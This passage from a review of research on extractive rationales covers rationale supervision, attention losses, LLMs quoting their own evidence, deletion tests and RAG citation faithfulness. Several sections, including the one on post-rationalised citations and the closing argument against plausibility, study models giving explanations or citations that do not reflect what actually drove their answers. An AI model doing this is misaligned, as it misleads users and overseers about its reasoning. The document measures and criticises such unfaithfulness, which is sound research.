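Jain and colleagues trained FRESH's tagger with 0, 20, 50 and 100% of the human rationales. Using them improved results slightly on Evidence Inference but not on MultiRC.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, offer a possible reason for the result on MultiRC. To estimate how much a perfect selector could gain, they trained BERT on complete texts and tested it on only the human-marked words. Accuracy on MultiRC rose from 68% to 74%. When they deleted marked words at random, this gain disappeared once about 40% of them were missing, while adding the same number of unmarked words lowered accuracy much less. A selector therefore has to find at least 60% of the marked words to help. With ordinary rationale supervision, their jointly trained model found only 53%.

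They then changed the supervision by penalising omissions more heavily than additions, making the selector choose whole sentences, and replacing the mask with a tag that marks each word as important or unimportant. The table gives label accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | BERT with the full text | Select-then-predict, labels only | Select-then-predict, human rationales | Best new variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
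| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 88.3 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 88.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

The best variant beat full-text BERT by 3.1 points on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, though the e-SNLI gain is not statistically significant. Carton and colleagues picked it from 72 variants (36 on e-SNLI), and the baselines had no comparable search, so the gains are probably somewhat too high. A regression over all the variants is more robust. In that regression, heavier penalties for omissions added an average of 1.7 points on MultiRC, whole sentences 1.5 and tags 1.2.

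All three winning models used tags, so their predictors read the complete text. They are not select-then-predict models, and Carton and colleagues acknowledge that the models' rationales offer only a weak guarantee that the important words determined the prediction. The select-then-predict model with ordinary supervision beat full-text BERT only on FEVER, by half a point.

### Human rationales that mislead a model

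Carton and colleagues also doubt that every human rationale is worth imitating. On MultiRC, BERT answered wrongly in 26% of cases when given only the marked words, and in about a quarter of those it would have answered correctly from the complete text. Together with the overall accuracies, these figures imply that restricting BERT to the marked words corrected about 13 answers in 100 and made about 7 wrong.

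Some human rationales omit evidence that a model needs. One FEVER claim is that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. According to the source text, the company has belonged to the Chinese conglomerate Wanda Group since 2016, but the human rationale leaves this out. A selector trained to imitate such rationales learns to leave out the sentence that decides the label.

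The choice of which words to mark can itself reveal the label. When Carton and colleagues also trained BERT on the marked words of e-SNLI, its accuracy on marked words alone rose to nearly 100%, while full-text BERT reached 89.7%. They attribute this to the annotation rules, which differed by label. A predictor that infers the label from the pattern of marks gains nothing it can use on new texts, where the words are chosen by a selector that doesn't know the label.

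Carton and colleagues tested whether leaving out poor rationales improves training, using a loss that ignores a human rationale whenever the predictor cannot predict the correct label from it. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on MultiRC, 0.9 on FEVER and 1.3 on e-SNLI. The selector also agreed less with the remaining rationales, perhaps because it had fewer examples to learn from. The tests are good evidence that some rationales mislead a finished classifier, but Carton and colleagues did not find a way to benefit from identifying them.

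### Whether sufficiency identifies useful rationales

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (November 2025) tests more widely whether human rationales help, and whether the sufficiency score predicts when they will. It uses 14 versions of six datasets: film-review sentences, two versions of HateXplain, e-SNLI, eight tasks about names and types of phrase, and two versions of AURC-8. In AURC-8, a model decides whether a sentence makes an argument on a topic such as the minimum wage. One version tests the model on topics it saw in training, and the other on new topics.

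They trained BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo on each version, three times with labels alone and three times with an extra loss that pulls the last layer's attention towards the marked words. The table counts the versions on which the extra loss raised the average F1, and those on which a rough confidence interval also excluded a decrease.

| Model | Higher average F1 (of 14) | Consistent improvement |
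|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0 |

The average rose in 27 of 56 combinations, about as often as one would expect if the human marks made no difference. BERT's F1 on AURC-8 rose by 14% on new topics and 1% on familiar ones, but none of the other three models gained on new topics. The attention loss had the same weight throughout, so tuning that weight might have revealed further gains.

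The researchers expected sufficient rationales to be more useful, because if the marked words alone support the label, a tagger should find them easily and a classifier should benefit from attending to them. But sufficiency was unrelated to the taggers' performance. For BERT, less sufficient rationales went with smaller gains from the attention loss (a correlation of −0.49), but with only six data points this could easily be chance (*p* = .33).

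At the level of single texts, the result was the opposite. For each model, the researchers compared accuracy on the tenth of texts with the least sufficient rationales and the tenth with the most sufficient ones, both on the task where the marks had helped most and on the task where they had helped least. The regularised BERT was 62 percentage points more accurate on the texts with the least sufficient rationales in the first task, and 15 points more accurate in the second. The gaps were 75 and 38 points for GPT-Neo, 9 and 4 for Pythia, and 1 and −7 for ModernBERT. The researchers conclude that sufficiency measures how much the unselected text contributes to a prediction, and they rename it "contextual impact".

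That reading of the formula is right, but part of the pattern comes from how the score is defined. The study measures the fall in the probability of the *correct* label. If a classifier gives that label a probability of .10, and so gets the text wrong, the fall cannot exceed .10, however bad the rationale, whereas a probability of .95 allows a fall of up to .95. The original classifier will therefore have labelled most of the highest-scoring texts correctly, and the regularised classifier will probably get most of them right too.

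A comparison of the two HateXplain versions has a similar weakness. For all four models, rationales that included disputed words were more sufficient than those limited to words every annotator marked, and they usually helped training more. The researchers take this as a reason to keep disputed words. But including those words makes rationales longer, and longer rationales score better on sufficiency anyway, so only the training result supports keeping them.

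### Attention that matches the marks

An attention loss makes a model's attention resemble the human marks. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) examines whether other attribution methods then also point to the marked words, as they should if the model relies on those words more.

They trained a version of RoBERTa for long texts on SST-2 with 15 random starting points per condition. They measured how often, as a percentage, a marked word ranked above an unmarked one, so 50 is chance. They examined the top layer's attention and four methods that take the whole network into account, including attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. They also tried a stricter kind of training, which minimises the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss close to the lowest value the model can reach. The last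 row averages their F1 scores on four other collections of reviews.

| Attribution method | Labels only | Attention loss | Attention loss, strict | Rollout loss, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 81.3 |
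| *F1 on other reviews* | 90.1 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 88.1 |

The ordinary attention loss more than doubled the agreement between the top layer's attention and the human-marked words. It hardly affected the other measures, apart from a small rise for ALTI, and did not change the lower layers' attention. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model satisfies the loss where it applies and keeps using other words in the lower layers. The loss still improved the average result on unfamiliar reviews, mainly because fewer training runs turned out badly. Reliance on the marked words barely changed, so it is unlikely to have caused the improvement.

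The strict rollout loss shifted every method towards the marked words, but F1 fell by two points on unfamiliar reviews and from 94.4 to 91.1 on SST. The quality of the marks may partly explain this drop. Ferreira and colleagues derived them automatically from SST's phrase ratings, and *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* had found SST's rationales to be a poor basis for predicting the label. F1 might fall less on a dataset with better rationales.

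*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (AAAI 2026) introduces Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), which uses a loss to align a single attention head in layer 8 of BERT with human rationales, then displays the words to which that head attends most. The loss applies only to posts labelled offensive or hateful. The baselines include plain BERT, a BERT with supervised attention from an earlier study, and BERT-MRP, which is first trained to predict hidden parts of the human rationales and then trained on the task. The paper uses the ERASER metrics, in which lower sufficiency is better.

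| Model and source of the rationale | Macro F1 | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention | .674 | .130 | .497 | .778 | .447 | .057 |
| BERT, LIME | .674 | .118 | .468 | .747 | .436 | .008 |
| Earlier supervised BERT, attention | .687 | .120 | .411 | .626 | .424 | .160 |
| Earlier supervised BERT, LIME | .687 | .112 | .452 | .722 | .500 | .004 |
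| BERT-MRP, attention | .699 | .141 | .504 | .745 | .479 | .067 |
| SRA, attention | .682 | .539 | .651 | .753 | .417 | −.013 |

SRA's IOU F1 is 2.4 times the .222 reached by the best baseline, an older type of network. The loss targets this overlap by rewarding the head for attending to the marked words. But SRA's AUPRC is lower than that of plain BERT's attention, so the head did not rank the words better overall.

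SRA was not trained on the deletion scores, so they are a fairer test of faithfulness, but the results are mixed. SRA has the best sufficiency of the BERT models in the table and the lowest comprehensiveness. On the Portuguese data, its comprehensiveness was .454, against .909 for LIME applied to a classifier built on the same language model. LIME has an advantage in deletion tests, and comparing scores between different classifiers is unreliable, but these figures do not support the claim that SRA's explanations are more faithful. The loss also supervises only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, so the classifier could satisfy the loss with that head and base its prediction on the others.

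The supervision did little harm to classification. However, SRA scored lower than plain BERT (.714 versus .762) on a measure of how well a model separates toxic from normal posts that mention an identity group.

### Training on the faithfulness scores

If imitating people doesn't tie the rationale to the prediction, the training can demand the tie directly, as UNIREX does with its comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses. Chan and colleagues train a classifier that reads the whole text and a selector that imitates human marks, either as separate networks or with most of their parameters shared. The comprehensiveness loss is

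max(−*m*, ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* \ *r*)) + *m*,

where ℓ is the ordinary classification loss for the correct label and *m* is a margin. Suppose that *m* is 1, ℓ is 0.1 for the complete review and 0.4 once "the story is dull" is missing. The penalty is then 0.7, and it reaches zero when the loss on the shortened review is at least 1.1. The sufficiency loss reverses the two signs and uses the rationale alone in place of the shortened review.

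Chan and colleagues score their models on the quantities that these losses target, and in an experiment on SST the scores closely followed the choice of loss. With both losses, the version with shared parameters reached a comprehensiveness of .302 and a sufficiency of .113. With the comprehensiveness loss alone, comprehensiveness rose to .350 and sufficiency worsened to .310. Accuracy and agreement with human marks barely changed. The classifier had evidently learned to react to shortened texts in whatever way the loss rewarded. A planted cue would be a better test than these scores, because it doesn't depend on how the classifier treats fragments.

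One variant has separate networks for the classifier and the selector, and trains on human marks without either faithfulness loss. The classifier learns only from the labels and the selector only from the marks, so nothing connects the displayed words to the prediction. Among the methods trained on human marks, this variant had the highest agreement with people and the highest label scores, but the worst faithfulness.

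Yet it also beat every baseline on the composite score that Chan and colleagues use to rank methods. The composite rescales each metric so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages faithfulness, plausibility and label performance with equal weight, so a method can make up for poor faithfulness with the other two. UNIREX's reported average gain of 32.9% is in this composite.

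### Random words as a control

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added the control that the other studies lack. One model learned to attend to the human-marked words in each text, and another to the same number of randomly chosen words, unmarked ones where possible. They ran this comparison with BERT and DeBERTa, a related model, using several attention losses on film reviews, hate speech and a task of recognising a writer's stance on a topic.

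Attention losses helped most when there were only 100 or 200 training texts, but training attention on random words often helped as much as training it on human-marked words. Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the loss acts as noise that keeps a model from memorising its training data. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that models could learn them only by memorising. Ordinary models began to memorise after 70 to 100 training steps, while models with an attention loss did not, whether they were trained on human marks or random words. Training on human marks also did not make explanations from SHAP, an attribution method, agree better with those marks.

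The result was different when Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a cue in a quarter, half or three quarters of 500 film reviews. They changed the punctuation at the ends of sentences to exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They then tested the models on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the cue reversed. The table gives the F1 score on unmodified reviews, then on reversed ones, for one loss function per model.

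| Model | Attention loss | Cue in 25% of training reviews | Cue in 75% of training reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | .89 / .07 | .55 / .00 |
| BERT | random words | .86 / .09 | .57 / .00 |
| BERT | human marks | .90 / .27 | .83 / .01 |
| DeBERTa | none | .89 / .51 | .88 / .05 |
| DeBERTa | random words | .94 / .52 | .93 / .20 |
| DeBERTa | human marks | .89 / .73 | .94 / .37 |

When three quarters of the training reviews contained the planted punctuation, training with human-marked words raised BERT's score on unmodified reviews from .55 to .83, while training with random words raised it only to .57. Herrewijnen and colleagues had excluded the planted punctuation from the random words, so steering attention away from punctuation cannot explain the difference. BERT learned more about sentiment with the human-marked words than without them, but it scored only .01 on reversed reviews,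 so it still followed the punctuation whenever punctuation and sentiment conflicted.

DeBERTa was less affected by the cue, and a heavier weight on the human marks generally strengthened the effect. With some of the other loss functions, human marks were no better than random words for DeBERTa. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

SHAP's explanations did not reflect this large change in behaviour, so an attribution method can miss a real shift in what a model relies on. This also weakens the argument of Ferreira and colleagues. The unchanged attributions they found make it likely that the attention loss altered little beyond the top layer, but only a behavioural test, such as reversing a cue, could confirm this.

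## Language models that quote evidence for their own answers

A chatbot can label the review of the sequel as *negative* and quote "the story is dull" in the same reply. One network generates both the label and the quotation after processing the whole review.

A language model writes one token at a time and computes each token from everything before it, meaning the input and the part of the reply that it has already written. If *x* is the input, *q* the quotation and *a* the answer, the probability of a reply is

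answer first: *p*(*a* | *x*) · *p*(*q* | *x*, *a*)

quotation first: *p*(*q* | *x*) · *p*(*a* | *x*, *q*)

A select-then-predict model instead computes *p*(*q* | *x*) · *p*(*a* | *q*), so words outside the selection can affect its answer only by affecting which words are selected. A language model conditions its answer on all of *x*. A quotation written after the answer cannot influence it. Even if the quotation comes first, the model may quote "the story is dull" and still answer *negative* because of "sequel" elsewhere in *x*.

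### From trained models to prompted ones

The first models of this kind learned from human rationales. In 2020, Narang, Raffel and colleagues introduced WT5. They started from T5, a model that treats every task as turning one text into another, and trained it to write the label followed by an explanation. For the film reviews and MultiRC, the explanation was a passage that people had marked. Because WT5 wrote the passage out word by word, it could write words that the input did not contain. Later that year, Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues introduced FiD-Ex, which avoided this by putting a marker before each input sentence and having the model output markers instead of text. It also split long documents into passages and encoded them separately.

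Both models, like a tagger, learned only to reproduce what annotators marked. Later models can follow a written instruction to quote their evidence, without training on human rationales. Researchers adopted this approach partly for convenience. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) point out that LIME and select-then-predict designs add a lot of computation to models that are already large, and that some models are available only through a company's interface.

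### Misquotation and the order of quoting and answering

Elbakian and Carton tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 texts from each of five datasets with human rationales. Three of them, MultiRC, WikiAttack and Evidence Inference, appeared in earlier sections. In SciFact, a model judges whether a research abstract supports or contradicts a claim, and in HealthFC it judges whether clinical evidence supports or contradicts a health claim. Both also have a label for insufficient information. The prompts included two solved examples per label.

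The table's second column gives the percentage of replies with no valid quotation (one that matches the input exactly) when the models quoted before answering. The last two columns give label accuracy without quoting, with the quotation after the answer, and with the quotation before it.

| Dataset | No valid quotation, GPT-4 / Gemini | GPT-4 accuracy: none / after / before | Gemini accuracy: none / after / before |
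|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 2.0 / 2.3 | .893 / .897 / .861 | .892 / .885 / .874 |
| SciFact | 0.3 / 0.0 | .843 / .870 / .833 | .820 / .837 / .841 |
| WikiAttack | 0.0 / 4.3 | .777 / .790 / .743 | .703 / .728 / .690 |
| Evidence Inference | 40.3 / 25.0 | .809 / .870 / .888 | .767 / .839 / .831 |
| HealthFC | 15.3 / 0.3 | .733 / .835 / .783 | .787 / .809 / .819 |

Misquotation was rare on the shorter texts and common on the clinical trial reports of Evidence Inference. Elbakian and Carton suggest that the length of the reports caused this. They also used GPT-4 Turbo, which they consider weaker than the original GPT-4, for the two datasets with long texts. Both GPT-4 versions and Gemini 1.5 Pro are several generations old, so current models probably misquote less often.

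The counts behind the accuracy figures weaken the evidence that quoting improves accuracy on Evidence Inference and HealthFC. GPT-4's accuracy of .888 on Evidence Inference is 159 correct answers out of 179, which excludes the 121 replies without a valid quotation. If GPT-4 misquoted mainly on the hardest reports, excluding those replies would raise its accuracy even if quoting did not help.

Elbakian and Carton state in their introduction that the order of quoting and answering doesn't matter. Their detailed results support this for Gemini, but GPT-4 scored significantly higher when it answered first on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC, by 3.6 to 5.2 points. They think that having to justify a label in advance slightly hurts the model. These scores don't show whether the answers depended on the quotations, because a model that settles on its answer while reading the input would score about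 the same in either order.

Developers who want a stronger guarantee could use two calls, one that quotes from the text and another that answers from the quotation alone. Elbakian and Carton tested only the second step, giving the models the human-marked evidence without the rest of the document. GPT-4's accuracy was .827 on MultiRC and between .850 and .920 on the other datasets. On WikiAttack it was .917, higher than with the full comment, probably because harmless comments have no marks, so an empty quotation reveals the label. If a model chose its own quotations, the first call could signal its decision in the same way.

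### Whether bad quotations go with wrong answers

Elbakian and Carton regard prompted explanations as inherently unfaithful and ask the more practical question of whether a bad quotation is a sign that the answer is wrong. In their invented example, a moderation system removes a comment for a personal attack, but the passage it quotes shows that the writer used a swear word to praise a barbecue. A human moderator can therefore overrule the decision even without knowing what caused it.

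GPT-4's quotations overlapped much more with the human marks when its label was right. On SciFact, the average F1 was .76 for correct labels and .11 for wrong ones, and on WikiAttack it was .85 and .15. These gaps come partly from how people annotated the data. If GPT-4 calls a harmless comment an attack and quotes three words from it, all three count as errors, because annotators marked nothing. The same applies when it finds support in a SciFact abstract that has none. On WikiAttack, precision was .85 for correct labels and .18 for wrong ones, while recall hardly differed (.94 and .92), which fits this explanation. On MultiRC, where every question has marked sentences, the F1 gap was much smaller, at .71 against .59.

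Gemini's results are hard to use. Its reported mean F1 for correct answers on Evidence Inference is .83, which is impossible with a mean precision of .63 and a mean recall of .61 if all three are averages over the same texts.

Elbakian and Carton also looked at the texts where a model had missed most of the marked evidence. GPT-4 missed most of it in 150 cases on HealthFC. In 97 of those cases, it labelled the claim correctly both when they supplied the marked evidence and when they deleted it from the document. They infer that these documents contained other good evidence. GPT-4 may also have known the answer from its training data, in which case no passage in the document would be a faithful rationale.

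### Masking the words that a model names

Two studies applied deletion tests to words that models had named as their own evidence, and compared the results with those of attribution methods.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, tested Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B on two tasks. One was classifying the sentiment of SST sentences, including Danish and Italian translations. The other used RaFoLa, a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked signs of forced labour such as excessive overtime. Each model first classified the text. If it was right, the researchers asked it which words were the evidence. At first the models returned about 80% of the words in an SST sentence, while people had marked about 30%, so the researchers capped the number of words at the number people had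 marked.

On the English SST sentences, the words the models chose agreed with the human marks at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60, except for Mixtral's, which scored 0.32 to 0.35. Agreement on the forced-labour articles ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the model and the type of abuse. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that traces the output back through the network's layers, showed almost no agreement with the human marks on either task.

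Brandl and Eberle then masked the selected words and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. They found about the same fall for words chosen by the models, by people and by LRP, and concluded that self-explanations are as faithful as LRP. But LRP often gave the highest scores to words in the instructions, such as the definition of the abuse, so it was a weak baseline for finding evidence in the article. There was also no cap on how much text the models could select from the forced-labour articles. Llama 3.1 selected 23% of the text as evidence of abuse of vulnerability, where people had marked 5%, and masking more text tends to lower the probability more.

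Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked models to name the most important words for their predicted label, masked those words and measured how often the label changed (the flip rate). On e-SNLI, the flip rate was almost uninformative for models that had not been fine-tuned, because Llama 2 and Mistral gave most sentence pairs the same label. Masking every word changed none of their answers.

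Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models on each task first. The table shows the percentage flip rates after fine-tuning for the words each model named, the words that input × gradient scored highest, random words and the words people marked. MedicalBios contains short biographies, each labelled with the person's medical profession.

| Model | Dataset | Words the model named | Input × gradient | Random words | Human marks |
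|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | e-SNLI | 16.3 | 41.3 | 27.0 | 50.0 |
| Mistral 7B | FEVER | 7.3 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 18.7 |
| Mistral 7B | MedicalBios | 8.9 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 14.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | e-SNLI | 33.0 | 46.0 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | FEVER | 8.3 | 11.3 | 7.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | MedicalBios | 14.2 | 16.8 | 5.3 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | e-SNLI | 22.3 | 46.0 | 28.3 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | FEVER | 11.3 | 14.0 | 8.7 | 18.0 |
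| Llama 3 8B | MedicalBios | 16.1 | 18.8 | 0.9 | 22.3 |

Input × gradient beat the models' own choices in all nine rows. The gap is convincing only on e-SNLI, where two of the models chose words that mattered less than random ones. A three-point gap is a difference of nine texts on FEVER, which has 300, and about three on MedicalBios, which has about 100.

The test also disadvantages the models' own choices. Fayyaz and colleagues note that a model may name too few words, or words that aren't in the input, which leaves less to mask. Fine-tuning trained the models to classify and not to explain, and on e-SNLI it lowered the agreement between Llama 3's chosen words and the human marks from 43.1 to 30.0. On MedicalBios, where Llama 3 classified well before fine-tuning, its own words had a flip rate of 36.9%, against 28.8% for input × gradient. So the finding that attribution is more faithful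 depends partly on the fine-tuning.

Both studies used small open models from 2023 and 2024. Fayyaz and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo to name words as evidence. Its choices agreed with people's better than any other model's did, but the researchers did not run the masking test on it. It is uncertain whether the results hold for the much more capable models of 2026.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured how well selected text helps an observer predict a model's behaviour. They gave the observer, GPT-5 mini, a Wikipedia passage, a question with the tested model's answer, and a second question about the same passage, then asked it to predict the tested model's second answer. Adding the sentence that an attribution method had ranked as most influential for the first answer improved these predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 points for three models of 7 or 8 billion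 parameters. Adding the most influential words instead changed them by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. The tested models did not choose the selected text, so the result shows the effect of its size but doesn't test whether models quote honestly. Still, a reader may learn little about a model from the isolated words in the two masking studies, even when those words are faithful.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

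Many chatbots answer from documents that a search system has retrieved, and cite a document after each sentence. The retrieved documents are the input, and the cited document serves as a rationale. Evaluations usually check whether the cited document supports the sentence. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this correctness and consider it insufficient. They define a citation as faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

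A model asked for the capital of Germany may take the answer from a retrieved document that names Berlin, or it may produce the answer from memory and then look for a document to cite. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that because the reply is the same in both cases, testing faithfulness requires examining the model's internal computation.

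Wallat and colleagues instead changed the documents, and report that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with smaller models and a control:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of its sentences and append them to a passage that it did not cite there.
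3. They run the model again and check whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

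The control measures how often a model would have cited the passage without the planted words. For passages that the first answer had not cited, this rate is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the model always gives the same output for the same input. In another variant of the test, the researchers planted words in passages that the answer had already cited for a different sentence. The models cited these passages somewhere in the answer in 79% to 90% of cases, compared with 100% without the planted words, so the high rates are not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

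Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table gives the percentage of sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
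| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Training for correct answers did not make the citations more robust, though the study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more. The researchers had switched off the agents' own searches, so the result applies to citing from a fixed set of passages.

Khan and Bhuyan read the 14% as meaning that about one citation in seven is unfaithful, but the test measures only how often four copied words can redirect a citation. A citation that stays in place may also be post-rationalised, for example if the original passage shares more words with the answer than the altered one does. The rates also can't be compared directly with the 57%, which came from Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, and a different scoring rule. The original study counted only cases where the planted words reappeared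 in the new answer. Khan and Bhuyan found that the words reappear in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody has planted them.

### Training models to cite the text they used

Researchers have also tried to reward a model for citing what its statement depends on. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, did this with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that writes a statement and then the numbers of the sentences that support it. Let *C* be the complete document, *E* the cited sentences and *r* the statement. The reward adds the fall in the statement's log probability when the cited sentences are missing to the change when only they remain:

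[log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* \ *E*)] + [log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C*)] = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* \ *E*)

The two terms of the reward are comprehensiveness and sufficiency on a logarithmic scale, with the sign of sufficiency reversed. Suppose the model writes "The reviewer was bored by the plot" about a three-sentence review and cites the sentence "The story is dull". The statement has a log probability of −2.0 given the full review, −7.0 without the cited sentence and −2.5 given only that sentence (invented numbers). Removing the sentence lowers the log probability by 5.0 and keeping only that sentence lowers it by 0.5, so the reward is 5.0 − 0.5 = 4.5.

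Chuang and colleagues had the model propose ten citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. They also trained the model on 2,000 documents to prefer the improved citations to its original ones. The reward's term for the full document cancels out, as it does in the combined deletion score that Hsia and colleagues manipulated. The danger of manipulation is smaller here because the training pairs differ only in their citations, so nothing directly rewards the model for reacting differently to fragments.

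The model did learn another shortcut, which was to cite more text, because the improved citations tended to be slightly longer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, its citation F1 fell from 64.1 to 60.5. The researchers then padded the shorter original citations with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished them from the improved ones, and F1 rose to 71.5.

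Across the five datasets of the LongBench-Cite benchmark, citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with the first method, 77.9 with the second and 79.1 with both, while the answers stayed about as accurate. This F1 is based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences support the statement, which Wallat and colleagues define as correctness. Chuang and colleagues trained for citations that identify the sources a model actually used, but their main results do not test this. If the model already knows a fact, deleting the source barely changes the probability of the model's statement, so the reward gives little guidance about what to cite.

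Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used a reward tied more closely to the cause of an answer. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that did not, and 0 otherwise. In one of their examples, the question is why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. If adding "secretly" changes the model's answer from being helpful to taking credit, the explanation should mention "secretly".

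Their measure is the correlation between influence and mention across many questions. Suppose that 20 of 100 insertions change the answer, and that the explanations mention 15 of those and 10 of the other 80. The correlation is then

(15 × 70 − 10 × 5) / √(25 × 75 × 20 × 80) ≈ 0.58.

A model that mentions every inserted word gets no credit, because its mentions don't show which words influenced its answer. Training raised the correlation between mention and influence from near zero to as much as 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and to as much as 0.69 on question types absent from the training data. Ordinary supervised training taught the models to predict which insertions would change their answers, but they still left those words out of their explanations.

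The explanations were free text, so the experiment shows only that a small model can learn to name an influential part of its input. The learned behaviour also generalised poorly. Training on random words helped Llama somewhat with inserted phrases that suggest the user's opinion, but it did not help Qwen. Training on those phrases did not help either model with random words.

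## Whether plausibility should be a goal

Rationale supervision trains a model to show the words that people would have marked, and many researchers count a closer match as progress. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021) argue that matching human markings should not be a goal at all. Their argument starts from what people want when they ask for an explanation.

### The argument against plausibility

Drawing on the social sciences, Jacovi and Goldberg write that people may explain things to each other to understand something better, to check or correct the other person's understanding, to assign blame, or to justify a decision and persuade someone that it was right. Persuasion differs from the other reasons because the listener may not want it. Someone who asks why a classifier labelled a review *negative* wants to know how it arrived at that label, not to be persuaded of it, even if the label is correct.

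Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the purpose of plausibility is to persuade, so they call it an incentive of the explainer and not a property of the explanation. Training a model to produce plausible rationales therefore gives it an objective that conflicts with the user's. The conflict matters most when the model is wrong, because a convincing rationale then makes the error look justified. They compare this to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie, and conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is "an ethical issue". They would rather have a model show its steps accurately and let users judge whether the steps are plausible.

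A year earlier, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) described a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. Suppose, to invent some details, that the explanation cites earlier convictions but the prediction depended on the defendant's address. The judge would then be relying on a reason that played no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

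The weakest premise in the argument against making plausibility a goal is that training for it rewards persuasion. The loss in rationale supervision compares the words the model selects with the words people marked as evidence for the correct label, and it does not measure what readers believe. If a model trained this way mislabels a review, its rationale may still support the correct label, and the contradiction could warn a reader.

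A user study by Chan and colleagues included a model with this fault. Five annotators read 50 film-review sentences with highlighted words and guessed which of two labels the model had output. For A2R+P, a select-then-predict model with rationale supervision, they guessed correctly only 41.2% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The model had often output the wrong label while highlighting words that people would mark for the right one. The annotators were still as confident as with any other model's rationales (2.83 out of 4, against 2.77 for the next best). When they also saw the model's label and rated how well the rationale fitted it, they gave A2R+P 2.97 out of 5, the lowest score in the study. So the rationales misled readers about the model's output, but readers noticed the mismatch once they knew the label. The annotators agreed only slightly with each other on these ratings,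 so small differences mean little.

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is stronger when the rationale fits the model's own label, as when the word "Iran" leads a selector to display "disappointed". Language models do something similar when they justify their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found such explanations persuasive when the answer was wrong. Those explanations were free text, not extracted rationales. A direct test would give users one classifier with two sets of rationales, only one set trained to resemble human rationales, and count the wrong outputs that users accept with each set. Chan and colleagues' study comes close, but it measured whether readers could guess the output, not whether they accepted it.

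### Disputing, debugging and taking advice

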